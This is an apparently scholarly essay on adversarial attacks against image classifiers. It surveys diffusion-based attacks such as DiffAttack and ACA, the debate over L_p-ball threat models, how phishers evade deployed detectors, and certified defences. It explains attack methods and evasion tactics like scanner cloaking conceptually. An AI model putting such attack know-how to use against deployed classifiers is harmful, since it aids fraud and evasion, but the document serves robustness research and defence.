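Diffusion models removed much of the problem of scale. They learn to remove noise from images, and produce a picture by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps, usually guided by a text prompt. Stable Diffusion and similar models work on a compressed code for the picture, called a latent. DDIM is a deterministic version of this process, so an attacker can run it backwards from a real photograph to a noisy latent, change the latent a little, and run it forwards again. The new picture resembles the original but may differ in shapes, textures and small objects.

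In *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) object that earlier attackers chose by hand which content to alter. Their method, ACA, changes the image's latent representation in whatever direction raises the classifier's loss. In their slides for the paper, they justify this by assuming that a generator well trained on natural images can produce only realistic ones, so that any movement in the latent space gives another plausible photograph. Calculating the gradient through every denoising step takes a lot of computation, so ACA uses an approximation that avoids most of it.

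*Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2023) introduced DiffAttack, which also runs DDIM backwards, but only for several steps, so that much of the original picture survives. DiffAttack changes the latent because, when its developers tried changing the text prompt's embedding, the resulting images rarely fooled other models. According to *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), DiffAttack adds two terms to the loss. One disturbs the links between parts of the picture and words in the prompt, and the other preserves the links between different parts of the picture, which keeps the layout stable.

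Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) point out in *SCOOTER* that ACA and some other content-preserving attacks still limit the change by an L_p norm, but measure it in the latent space. A small change there can be a large change in pixels, and it can be easy to see. People in the same study noticed the alterations made by all three diffusion attacks and all three colour attacks tested.

In 2024 Zhang, Zhang and Wischik recast the whole problem as drawing samples from a probability distribution. Zhang and colleagues, who build on that work, write it as a product:

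p_adv(x′) ∝ p_vic(x′) × p_dis(x′)

The victim density p_vic is proportional to exp(−c × loss), where the loss is small when the model gives the attacker's chosen label. The distance density p_dis is proportional to exp(−distance from the original). The sampler draws from the product of the two, so a picture is more likely to be drawn if its loss and distance are both small. Suppose picture A has a distance of 1 and a loss of 4, and picture B has a distance of 3 and a loss of 1. With c = 1, the products are exp(−5) for A and exp(−4) for B, so the sampler is about 2.7 times as likely to draw B. With c = 0.5, they are exp(−3) and exp(−3.5), so the sampler is more likely to draw A.

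If the distance is the squared L_2 norm, p_dis is a Gaussian centred on the original and the formula describes a traditional attack. But p_dis can be any distribution centred on the original, including a diffusion model fitted to the original alone. A version of the picture with the dog's head turned may then have a high density under p_dis even though most of its pixels have changed. To draw a sample, the attacker runs the diffusion model and adds a term from the classifier's gradient at every denoising step.

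### What newer attacks count as content

Since 2025, several attacks have moved further from the single starting picture, and each treats something different as the content to preserve.

Zhang and colleagues (2025) take the content to be a subject, such as one particular corgi. They fine-tune an image generator on a few photographs of the corgi, then use prompts written by a language model to generate images of it in many poses and places. They fit a diffusion model to this enlarged set and use it as p_dis. They prove that, under mild conditions, spreading out p_dis brings it closer to p_vic, and they report higher success rates than with a single photograph. The success rates are higher partly because of the definition, since an attacker who may use any picture of the corgi has more pictures to choose from.

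Hu and colleagues treat the content as whatever a sentence describes. In place of human judgement, they rely on the diffusion model's ability to follow the sentence and on an L_2 limit on how far the attacked generation may drift from an ordinary one. They warn that if gradients are passed through the whole generator, the search may find a latent that makes the generator malfunction, so that the picture no longer matches the sentence and the classifier is not at fault. Using only the gradient at the current step avoids this, but the direction it gives may be useless by the end of generation. As a compromise, they generate a rough version of the finished picture in one to four quick steps before each update and take the gradient from that. They apply the same method to three-dimensional objects, averaging the attack over many camera positions.

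NatADiff, by Collins and colleagues (2026), preserves only the class. It generates each picture from noise with a prompt that names both the true class and the wrong class the attacker wants, which steers the picture towards sharing features of both. Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, note that NatADiff does not explicitly require the main subject to be preserved. A picture halfway between a dog and a fox may well fool a classifier, but people might also disagree about which animal it shows.

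To preserve the subject even under a strong attack, Jiang and colleagues add a second, less prominent object, called a carrier, to the background. Their method scales every update to a fixed overall size, so a large gradient in one region leaves less of the update for the others. Suppose the subject is a dog, and the gradient has length 3 on the dog and 4 on the rest of the picture. The total length is the square root of 9 + 16, or 5, so the dog's update has relative size 3/5. If a carrier adds a gradient of length 12, the total becomes 13 and the dog's update falls to 3/13. The researchers caution that this does not guarantee the dog will be intact in the final picture.

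The carrier can be unrelated to the wrong label, share some features with that class, or be an object of that class, and attacks transfer best in the last case. But if the attacker wants the label "teapot" and puts a teapot next to the dog, "teapot" is a correct label for something in the image. Calling this output an error assumes that the model should label the main subject.

All these methods need gradients from the attacked model or from a substitute. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses only the attacked model's output probabilities. At each denoising step, the attack tests small changes to the latent and keeps or combines those that make a wrong label more likely. The diffusion model continues to reconstruct the original photograph, which preserves its content, here meaning its class and general appearance.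 With 720 queries per image, the attack reduced the average accuracy of eleven ImageNet models to 12.1%, compared with 17.7% for the best attack that relied on substitutes. The comparison is uneven because attacks on a substitute get no feedback from the attacked model. One variant steers the image towards the attacked model's second-choice label, which works better when few queries are allowed but can introduce visible features of the wrong class.

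Making an attack stronger can change the content it is supposed to preserve. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) treats visual consistency and attack strength as conflicting goals and handles them in two separate stages.

### One family at a time

However good the search, each attack covers only a small part of what people would accept as the same content. The simpler methods show this most clearly:

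| Attack | Parameters for a 32 by 32 image | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation and shift | 3 | Colours and the shapes of objects |
| Smooth warping | 2,048 | Lighting and the range of colours |
| Hue and saturation shift | 2 | Positions, outlines and the value channel |
| ColorFool | 2 per region | Positions, lightness and the colours of people |
| Natural Color Fool | 9, after the choice of colour scheme | Positions and outlines |

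The generative attacks cover more, but we can't list their limits. A diffusion model rarely produces scenes unlike its training images, and nobody knows exactly which scenes it leaves out.

A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust to content-preserving changes in general, because even a perfect search covers only its own family of changes. Engstrom and colleagues' grid search reduced the ordinary CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 66.17% using only shifts, 24.71% using only rotations, and 2.80% using both together. Someone who had tested only shifts would have overstated the model's accuracy under the combined edits by more than 60 points. None of these searches included changes of colour, background or pose.

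## The case for moving research away from the L_p ball

Rotations, recolourings and small pixel changes each cover only part of what an attacker might do, so researchers have to choose which to study. Critics of the L_p ball want them to base that choice on what real attackers need. Gilmer and colleagues, who state this view most fully, reviewed more than fifty papers on defences against small changes. Many of these papers call such changes a security threat, so Gilmer and colleagues asked which real systems an attacker could harm with them.

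### Looking for an attacker who must go unnoticed

Nearly all the papers confine the attacker to an L_p ball around a random example. That rule would suit security research if some attacker had to start from a given input and make only changes that people wouldn't notice. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a product or service with such an attacker and found none.

Subtlety can help an attacker, because a subtle attack is easier to deny and may work for longer before anyone discovers it. But if a defence stops only invisible changes, the attacker can still try a visible one or start from a different input.

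The attackers who already exist face looser limits:

- People who stream a pay-per-view boxing match illegally have to get past software that compares their video with the original. Besides cropping the picture, some film a television screen.
- Someone who posts intimate pictures to harass the person in them needs that person to remain recognisable. The people who see the pictures are neither helping the attacker nor guarding the system.
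- Spammers put their advertisements into images that they design from scratch, so there is no original for the image to resemble.
- Malware authors can rewrite their programs however they like, provided the programs still do their harm.

Human guards constrain an attacker differently from an L_p ball. Suppose a face-recognition system looks for people banned from a building, and guards watch the entrance for anything odd. A banned person needs a disguise that passes for a real, uncovered face, but it doesn't have to resemble their own.

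Even if some attacker had to go unnoticed, the L_p ball would be a poor model of that attacker. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a set of pictures that all lie at the same L_2 distance from one photograph, though some look far more different from it than others. Raising epsilon doesn't help, because the larger ball includes obvious damage along with harmless changes.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) makes a milder version of the argument. It accepts that simplified problems help a field progress, but advises researchers not to concentrate too heavily on any one of them. It points out that malware need not resemble harmless software, and that pirates evading a copyright filter are not limited to small L_p changes, since they can also rotate the image or distort it in some new way. The paper calls for research on attacks that people can see and on attacks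 whose type the defender does not know beforehand.

### Cheaper ways to cause the same error

Papers on small perturbations often give the example of an attacker subtly altering a stop sign so that self-driving cars fail to recognise it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that an attacker who wants cars to crash could knock the sign over. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle and in any light, while a subtle alteration takes expertise and may not fool the model in the car. The attacker could also put a bag over the sign. The best-known experiments with altered stop signs used conspicuous stickers, so they did not keep to small perturbations.

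Wind can blow road signs over, and some junctions lack a sign they should have. A car therefore needs a control system that stays safe when the sign detector fails. Hendrycks and colleagues add the case of signs a driver should ignore, such as one printed on a shirt or one a traffic officer is holding upside down. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that anyone would want a detector that resists tiny changes but makes more mistakes on ordinary signs.

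They apply the same test to three other popular examples:

| Proposed attack | Why an attacker would choose something else |
|---|---|
| A number plate with small changes that make a traffic camera misread it | People can review the photographs, and drivers can contest a fine. Mud or a cover hides the plate from human reviewers too. |
| A cheque that a cash machine reads as a larger amount | A bank teller who looks at the image will see the mismatch and reverse the payment. Ordinary forgery has no such mismatch. |
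| Patterned glasses that make a face-recognition system see an authorised person | A guard may compare the faces. A good prosthetic disguise would fool the guard as well. |

An adversarial sticker on a road sign may work for longer than knocking the sign down. Everyone can see a fallen sign, and a road crew will put it back up, but a sticker that looks like ordinary vandalism might stay for months. Gilmer and colleagues themselves list longer use among the benefits of subtlety. However, the sticker only has to look unremarkable, and it can do that while changing the sign by far more than any usual epsilon.

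### The test-set attack

Gilmer and colleagues use the test-set attack to check whether a set of rules for attackers makes sense. In this attack, the attacker submits unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. Every defence they surveyed is vulnerable to it, and many make it easier by raising the error rate on unaltered inputs.

Current models still have this problem. Going by the ImageNet accuracies given earlier, an attacker who submits random test photographs would need about 11 tries on average to find an error in the best conventional model, and fewer than 5 in the most robust model on RobustBench. One error may be enough because, as Goodfellow notes, the attacker can then submit the same input repeatedly.

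People with no apparent expertise fool image classifiers for fun. Gilmer and colleagues searched Twitter for pictures that had fooled "Not Hotdog", a phone app that decides whether a photo shows a hot dog. They found that users had fooled it with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume. A blog post about their paper, *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), concludes that the first threat to plan for is "an army of internet trolls trying all sorts of stupid things".

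Ordinary errors and errors caused by small changes may also be mathematically linked. Gilmer and colleagues had earlier studied an artificial high-dimensional dataset for which they could prove a limit on how robust a model with a given error rate can be. Their networks were already close to that limit for L_2 changes, so they could become much more robust only by making fewer ordinary errors. An attacker could reliably find mistakes even when the model erred on fewer than one in 100 million random inputs. Nobody had shown that such a tight limit holds for real images.

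Goodfellow, a co-author, disagrees with this part of the paper. His co-authors argue that a model is easier to attack if it makes mistakes on a larger volume of possible inputs. Goodfellow replies that volume usually doesn't matter. The fast one-step attack from 2015 computes a single altered picture for each original. Together these pictures take up zero volume in the space of possible images, yet an undefended model gets most of them wrong, and anyone with access to the model can find them with one calculation each. For security, it matters more whether attackers can easily find an error, repeat it and use it against other models. In a lecture the same year, Goodfellow added that if two models make equally many errors, defenders should prefer the one that is less confident when it is wrong, or one with some randomness that keeps it from repeating a mistake on the same input.

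Goodfellow would therefore accept some loss of ordinary accuracy if attacks are common enough. Let p be the share of inputs that come from an attacker. If all errors are equally costly, the defence breaks even when:

p × (accuracy gained on attacked inputs) = (1 − p) × (accuracy lost on ordinary inputs)

In one comparison from 2018, a defended ImageNet model was worth using only if attacks made up at least 7.1% of its inputs. By the same calculation with RobustBench scores, the top CIFAR-10 model breaks even when attacks make up about 1.5% of inputs, because it gains 73.71 points on attacked images and loses 1.10 on clean ones compared with an ordinary model. On ImageNet, the gain is at most 62.12 points and the loss is 12.2, so the break-even share is at least 16%.

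These thresholds apply only to attackers who stay inside the ball. If attackers cover the object or submit ordinary photographs, the gain may be zero or negative, in which case no value of p will justify the defence. Goodfellow's reply therefore weakens the claim that higher test error always means lower security. But it doesn't show that defences against small changes are worth the higher test error, because that depends on how many attackers use small changes.

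### An experiment with handwritten digits

Gilmer and colleagues also tested a good defence against an attacker who leaves the ball. They chose the model that Madry and colleagues had trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Other researchers had repeatedly failed to break it within that limit. Gilmer and colleagues imagined that the model had to stop someone from uploading banned pictures of a particular person, but they required the attacker's images to show a recognisable digit instead of a recognisable person.

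Their attack changes only the background, and they define the background in two steps:

1. The foreground is every pixel within distance 2 of a pixel whose value is above 0.7, counting horizontal and vertical steps. A pixel one step across and one step down from a bright stroke belongs to the foreground, but a pixel two across and one down does not, unless it is close to some other bright pixel.
2. The background is everything else, and the attacker can set those pixels to any value.

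The attack leaves the digit's strokes and a narrow margin around them unchanged, so people can still read the digit. The model's robust accuracy under this attack was 0%.

In a second, even simpler attack, the attacker draws a line across the image in a random direction, submits the result, and tries another line if the model classifies it correctly. This requires no knowledge of the model's weights, design or training data, and it took a median of 6 queries to find an error.

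A larger epsilon would not have fixed this. Turning 500 black background pixels white, for example, moves an image an L_2 distance of about 22, while the closest 4 and 9 in Goodfellow's comparison were 2.83 apart. A ball large enough to include the altered background would also include pictures of other digits. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that better defences against perturbations inside the ball are unlikely to stop such attacks.

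The experiment is narrow, and Gilmer and colleagues were not surprised by its outcome. MNIST digits have plain black backgrounds, so the model was never trained on images with stray lines. Training it on digits with lines across them might well remove most of those errors, since such training has sometimes taught networks to handle one specific kind of random change. But the model could still be vulnerable to the next kind someone tries. The experiment does establish that a model can have the best robust accuracy of its time and still fail against an attacker with no skill.

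### What became of the toy problem

When Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed the norm ball as a toy problem in 2015, they hoped its solution would also work elsewhere. In the 2018 lecture, Goodfellow described the kind of solution he had had in mind, a simple change to how networks learn that would make them do well both inside the ball, where researchers can measure the result, and outside it, where measuring is hard.

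By 2018, the best defences came from training directly on the L_p benchmark's score, as adversarial training does. Goodfellow called this outcome disappointing because the defences did not carry over to other kinds of attack. The adversarially trained MNIST model failed even when attackers switched from L_infinity to L_1, which adds up the sizes of all the pixel changes. The blog post on trolls compares the field to someone searching for a lost key under a streetlight, because researchers had thoroughly ruled out adversarial examples inside the L_p ball when they were easy to find just outside it.

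Even inside the L_p ball, researchers had trouble measuring robustness. By 2018, three papers had shown that 18 published defences were weaker than reported, because the original tests relied on searches that failed to find the errors. Gilmer and colleagues suggest checking that a defence never scores better against a stronger attacker, since the stronger attacker can copy whatever the weaker one does. If a model appears more robust when the attacker can see its internals, the test is flawed. Several published defences showed this pattern.

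The L_p ball may have stayed popular because it is convenient. *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, another online commentary on the paper, suggests that researchers may have liked the problem because one short equation defines it and they could work on it without knowing anything about spam or malware.

Some of the benefit of defences against small attacks does extend beyond the L_p ball, at least when no attacker is choosing the corruption. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), which Gilmer co-wrote, found that models trained to resist small attacks also do better on randomly corrupted images. It also notes that adversarial training still leaves models sensitive to attacks slightly larger than those they trained on.

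Gilmer and colleagues think research on small changes can continue, but they ask researchers either to study a realistic attacker or to give a reason for their work other than security. They write that errors an attacker finds by optimisation are still errors and worth removing if possible, and they suggest presenting such work as a contribution to machine learning in general. In a footnote, Goodfellow calls it useful basic research that may later matter for security.

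### How attackers evade deployed classifiers

Gilmer and colleagues argued mostly from scenarios, which they described as sketches. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence from companies that run classifiers. Several of these researchers work in the security industry, including at Meta and Norton. They searched a public database of AI incidents, found none that involved adversarial examples or gradients, and then examined three cases.

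The first is a commercial detector of phishing sites, fake pages that trick people into giving away passwords. In July 2022, the detector was unsure about some 9,000 phishing pages and passed them to human experts. Apruzzese and colleagues found that the vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. They looked closely at a small subset of the rest and saw simple tricks that attackers have known for decades.

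Facebook's spam detector, the second case, has four layers. The upper layers block attacks that come in bulk, including repeated probing of the system, and they don't all use machine learning. Few events reach the bottom layer, where deep learning is most useful. An attack that could fool the neural network still fails if another layer stops it first. The system also doesn't respond immediately, so a spammer may get no feedback.

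The third case is a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector whose internals they could not see, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Research papers usually measure the effort behind an attack in queries, which leaves out the time people spend on it. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money.

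These cases can't show that nobody uses gradients. The phishing sample contains only pages that made the detector unsure, so it would exclude an attack successful enough to make the detector confident that a page was harmless. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it. They also quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says that the optimisation is cheap and the expensive part is building a tool that produces varied attacks. If software becomes cheaper to write, more attackers may find such a tool worthwhile.

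Later papers have mostly repeated the claim that real attackers don't use gradients, without adding new evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, says there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients, but cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) grants that real attackers may not use gradients, and models such an attacker as someone who optimises an input without them, by trying random edits and keeping the best.

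Whether attackers use gradients is also separate from whether they make small changes, since most of the diffusion and colour attacks described earlier use gradients to make large ones. If real attackers avoid gradients, those attacks are unrealistic too, and the evidence favours crude methods such as random lines.

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence about the size of the changes in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*. They ran research detectors on about 451,000 real phishing pages collected between 2021 and 2023, then examined 1,000 missed pages for each of six detectors. For the four detectors that look for a company's logo, visible differences from the genuine logo or page, such as new colours, added text or a missing logo, accounted for 55.5%, 73.6%, 35.1% and 76.0% of the misses. In the remaining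 cases, the logo looked much like the real one.

These near-identical logos are a problem for the critics' argument. Many scored just below the detector's similarity threshold for raising an alarm, and Ji and colleagues think that some attackers may be making subtle changes on purpose. Poor detectors could also explain many cases. The detector with the smallest share of visibly changed logos among its misses, 35.1%, is an older system that often matches logos to the wrong company. Some of the visible differences may not be attacks either. For one detector, 19.4% of the misses involved an outdated logo, which a careless criminal might have copied by accident.

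Ji and colleagues then altered logos themselves and paired them with look-alike web addresses. One detector, Phishpedia, caught 67.68% of the pages with untouched logos, 58.75% with small adversarial changes to the logos, 52.95% with visible changes, and 11.43% with no logo. Stronger small-change attacks might narrow the gap, but an attacker choosing among these methods would have little reason to compute small adversarial changes.

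Evidence from company inboxes suggests that many attackers don't try to fool the classifier's judgement of the content. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied 5,181 malicious emails that had passed every commercial filter at five companies between January and October 2024. Nearly half contained no link or other web content. Some of these asked the recipient to reply about an unpaid bill. Another 29.9% led to a working fake login page. Many attackers hid such pages from automated scanners, or used QR codes to move the victim to a phone outside the company's defences. Employees had reported all these emails, so the sample leaves out any that fooled everyone.

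*PhishLumos* (2025) found similar tactics in phishing links from 2023 to 2025. The site showed the scanner a different page or redirected it in 38.8% of the cases where automated tools failed to retrieve the phishing content. In another 37.6%, the page was unreachable or blocked the scanner, though some of those pages may simply have gone offline.

This evidence supports the critics' claim that real attackers rarely need small changes. It gives less support to studying recoloured or rotated pictures instead, because even a perfect image classifier can't recognise a page it never receives. Gilmer and colleagues account for this by recommending that researchers look at the whole system. Some defences don't require a more robust classifier. For example, a voice assistant can alert its owner whenever it receives a command, a phone can check the depth of a face as well as its picture, and a social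 network can ban someone after the first prohibited upload.

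## The case for keeping the L_p ball

An attacker who can hide a phishing page from the scanner doesn't need changes of 8/255 per pixel value. Defenders of the L_p ball accept most of this argument. In *Is Certifying L_p Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) grant that the usual L_p attacker is too weak, because real attackers can make changes outside the ball, and also too strong, because it is assumed to have exact control over every value the model receives. They also concede that few companies use certified defences and that the practical effect of about 8,000 papers on adversarial robustness remains unclear.

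Defenders of L_p-ball research still think it should continue, for three reasons. First, any safe model must at least be robust within the ball. Second, nobody can formally define "the same content", so nobody can certify a model against every change that preserves it. Third, L_p robustness improves models in ways unrelated to attacks.

### A minimum requirement

The first claim rests on one set of changes containing another. If epsilon is small enough that no change in the ball alters the content, every attack inside the ball is also a content-preserving attack. Therefore:

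worst-case accuracy under content-preserving changes ≤ worst-case accuracy inside the ball

The top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has a measured robust accuracy of 73.71%. An attacker who may make any content-preserving change can also use small L_p perturbations, so the model's accuracy against that attacker can be no higher, however well it handles rotations and unusual colours.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, including Goodfellow, make the case more cautiously in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences. They call the L_p threat model "highly limited" and say that robustness within it does not imply robustness to realistic attacks. But they think a model that fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail under a more realistic threat model too.

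The inequality holds only for attackers who can make every change in the ball. A pirate who crops a video or a vandal with a sticker cannot set each pixel value exactly, so they could never cause some of the failures inside the ball. Researchers also can't use a minimum requirement to decide what to work on first. Meeting it on ImageNet currently lowers ordinary accuracy by about 12 points, and the model would still be vulnerable to any attack outside the ball.

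Some reasons for the requirement involve no attacker. Carlini and colleagues point out that random testing rarely finds rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion inputs, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing it. A search designed to cause the failure may find it quickly. If a thorough search finds no failure, random noise of the same size is unlikely to cause one.

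Mangal and colleagues argue that a good model should also base its answers on features that people would accept as relevant, which they call conceptual soundness. Their example is a classifier that labels a cat as a dog because the picture contains a tennis ball. Adversarial noise has no meaning to a person, so a model that changes its answer because of it must be using some feature it shouldn't. This is a good argument for treating failures inside the L_p ball as defects, but a model can have no such failures and still rely on the tennis ball, because removing the tennis ball changes the picture by far more than epsilon.

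### Claims that others can refute

Carlini and colleagues give a different reason for setting precise limits on the attacker: a scientific claim must be falsifiable. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), the best-known of the papers that exposed weak defences that year, gives a good example, the claim that a defence keeps 90% accuracy when a white-box attacker can change each pixel value by up to 0.031. Anyone who pushes the accuracy below 90% within that limit has refuted the claim. If the designers claimed only that their defence resists "realistic changes", they could answer each successful attack by saying that the picture was not realistic.

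Fixed rules also limit what attackers can claim. If a defence is claimed to resist L_2 changes of up to 1.5, Carlini and colleagues require anyone claiming to break it to stay within that limit. An attack with a small L_infinity change but an L_2 change above 1.5 does not break the defence, though it may be useful research because it shows that the defence has limited value in practice. By this standard, the random lines that made the MNIST model from Madry and colleagues misclassify images did not break it, since the model was only meant to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel.

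A precisely defined set also lets researchers test the attack itself. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) describes a test in which researchers build a small two-class problem around a clean image so that the ball is certain to contain an adversarial example, and then run the attack. If the attack doesn't find one, it is too weak, and its failure against the real defence is little evidence that the defence is robust.

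These are good arguments for precision, but other sets can be just as precise. Engstrom and colleagues' grid of 775 rotations and shifts is an exact list that a computer can check in full, which is impossible for the ball. Gilmer and colleagues' background attack on MNIST also has an exact definition. The measurement argument is therefore a good reason to avoid vague definitions such as "the same content", but not to prefer the L_p ball to a stated range of angles.

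Robustness within the L_p ball is still hard to measure, even though the ball's rules are fixed. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that other researchers quickly showed most proposed defences to be wrong. In 2026, Scionis and colleagues tested 13 defences with new combinations of attacks. For L_2 changes, a combination limited to 4,000 queries matched or outperformed AutoAttack, the standard test, on 12 of them. Researchers also can't tell from AutoAttack's result how far it is from the worst case.

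### Why a certificate needs a formal set

A certificate avoids the problem of weak attacks because it is a proof about every change in a set. The property to prove is local robustness. A model F is locally robust at an image x if:

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ within L_p distance ε of x

A certifier is a program that tries to prove this property for a given image. It is sound if it never certifies an image that lacks the property, though it may fail to certify an image that has it.

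Certifying a model against all content-preserving changes would require replacing the ball with the set of every x′ that has the same content as x. Mangal and colleagues argue that nobody can write this set down in a form that a proof can use. One could instead train a second network to judge whether two images are similar, and certify the model on every image the judge accepts. They object that this is circular, because the judge is also a neural network, and an attacker can fool it and the classifier together.

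A certificate based on a learned distance can miss content-preserving changes, because the network that measures the distance can itself be attacked. Suppose a face classifier is certified to name Maria correctly in every picture within a learned distance of 0.5 from her original photograph. A version with a green face is at distance 0.3, so the certificate covers it. An attacker then adds faint noise that raises the measured distance to 0.7 and makes the classifier give the wrong name. People still see Maria with a green face, but the proof, though still valid, no longer covers the picture. Ruling this out would require certifying the distance network too, and that requires a definition of similarity that does not depend on another network.

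The objection is sound against any promise to cover all content-preserving changes, but it also applies to the L_p ball if we treat the norm as a measure of similarity. The red-tinted truck from the first section falls outside the ball, so an attacker can leave the certified set just by tinting the picture. However, the norm's errors are fixed and anyone can calculate them in advance, whereas a learned similarity measure may have errors that nobody knows about until an attacker finds them.

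Critics can also ask for robustness to one kind of content-preserving change, such as rotation, rather than to all of them. Mangal and colleagues themselves cite certificates for rotation, which bound the angle instead of the pixel changes. A range of 30 degrees either way is a one-dimensional ball, so methods developed for the L_p ball apply to it, and Mangal and colleagues count this as a reason to keep working on those methods. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on certification, describes a similar step for text, where the certificate bounds the number of edits to the input. Whether training a model against small pixel changes also makes it resist rotations or recolouring is a separate, empirical question.

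### How to compute a certificate

An exact method either proves local robustness or finds a counterexample. Doing this is NP-complete for common networks, and the time needed can grow exponentially with network size. Mangal and colleagues cite a 2021 competition in which the best methods took up to five minutes per image and settled at most 80% of the cases, even on a small network. Practical certifiers therefore fail to certify some robust images.

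One approach limits how fast the network's output can change. A network has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by some distance never moves the vector of output scores by more than L times that distance. For L_2 changes, the gap between the top two scores then shrinks by at most √2 × L per unit of distance, so the label is safe within:

certified radius = (top score − second score) / (√2 × L)

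If L is 1 and the top two scores are 0.9 and 0.4, the radius is 0.5/1.41, or about 0.35. The calculation needs only one ordinary run of the network.

Keeping the Lipschitz constant L small is difficult. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid upper bound on L, but for twenty layers that each stretch distances by up to 2, that bound is more than a million, and the certified radius is too small to be useful. Designers therefore build each layer so that its constant is at most 1, and train the network to keep the top two scores far apart. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network's top score leads the second by 10.2, but a perturbation with an L_2 size of about 0.07 can erase that lead. The constrained network has a certified radius of about 0.24. The attention layers in transformers, the design behind most large models, have no finite Lipschitz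 constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at comparable radii.

Randomised smoothing works with any network. It adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs the network on each copy, and takes the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the top two labels win shares p₁ and p₂ of the votes, the certified L_2 radius is:

(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

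Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64. Because the shares are estimated from a sample, the certificate holds only with high probability, and each prediction takes many runs of the network.

### From single images to a bound on accuracy

A certificate covers one image, but a user wants to know how often the model will be right under attack. Mangal and colleagues address this with verified robust accuracy, the share of images that the model labels correctly and that also receive a certificate. They prove that the model's accuracy cannot fall below this share if the attacker stays within epsilon.

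The theorem makes two assumptions about the task:

1. Any two images with different true labels are at least 2ε apart.
2. The true label is the same throughout the ball of radius ε around each ordinary image.

Write F* for the true labelling. Take an image x that counts towards verified robust accuracy, and let the attacker add any change δ of size at most ε. The proof is a chain of three equalities:

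F(x + δ) = F(x) = F*(x) = F*(x + δ)

Assume that the true label does not change inside the ball around an image. If the model labels the image correctly, and a certificate guarantees that the model's label cannot change inside the ball either, then the model also labels every attacked version in the ball correctly. Accuracy under attack is therefore at least the share of images that are both correctly labelled and certified. It may be higher, since the model can also get some uncertified images right.

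The chain does not use the first assumption directly, but the second assumption requires it. If a 4 and a 9 were less than 2ε apart, some image between them would lie in both balls and need both labels. In Goodfellow's comparison, the closest such pair in MNIST had an L_2 distance of 2.83, so both assumptions can hold on MNIST only if ε is at most about 1.41. Mangal and colleagues cite measurements in support of the first assumption on standard datasets. Researchers dispute whether the second holds at the usual values of ε.

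Researchers estimate verified robust accuracy on a test set, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the sampling error. If a model scores 80% on 10,000 randomly drawn images, its true verified robust accuracy is at least 78.8% with 95% confidence. Robust accuracy measured by running attacks has no such lower bound, because a stronger attack developed later could reduce a score of 80% to 50%.

The floor holds only if the starting images are chosen at random. An attacker who can pick the image can use one from the remaining 20%, as in the test-set attack. The theorem therefore protects against Gilmer and colleagues' first category of attacker, which they could not find in any real system, and only if that attacker stays in the ball.

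### Certified and wrong

A certifier can also run after deployment, with the model answering only if it can certify the input it has received and abstaining otherwise. Mangal and colleagues prove that an answered input "is not an adversarial example". An attacker limited to epsilon must have started from an image within epsilon of the submitted one. That image lies inside the certified ball around the submitted image, so the model gives both the same label.

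A certificate rules out only one of the kinds of error described earlier, a changed prediction. If the model mislabels the original image, the certificate guarantees the same wrong label for the altered one. As Brau and colleagues put it, a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct.

*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) introduced the Shadow Attack, which makes a classifier issue a certificate for a wrong label. The attack is not confined to an L_p ball. It penalises changes that are jagged, shift the average colour, or affect the red, green and blue channels differently. The resulting changes are mostly smooth lightening and darkening, which can be large in L_p terms and still hard to notice. To fool a smoothed classifier, the attack searches for an image that keeps the chosen wrong label under random noise, so that the vote across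 noisy copies is nearly unanimous.

On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, wrongly labelled attack images had an average certified radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for natural images. The attack was weaker on ImageNet, where attack images averaged 0.38 and natural images 0.61 at the same noise level. This may be partly because Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of the possible wrong labels. They also attacked eight large CIFAR-10 models with L_infinity certificates for 8/255. On average, those models certified a wrong label for 32.7% of the attacked images and the right label for 28.8% of the natural ones. Ghiasi and colleagues support their claim that the changes are hard to notice with example pictures, and did not test it on human viewers.

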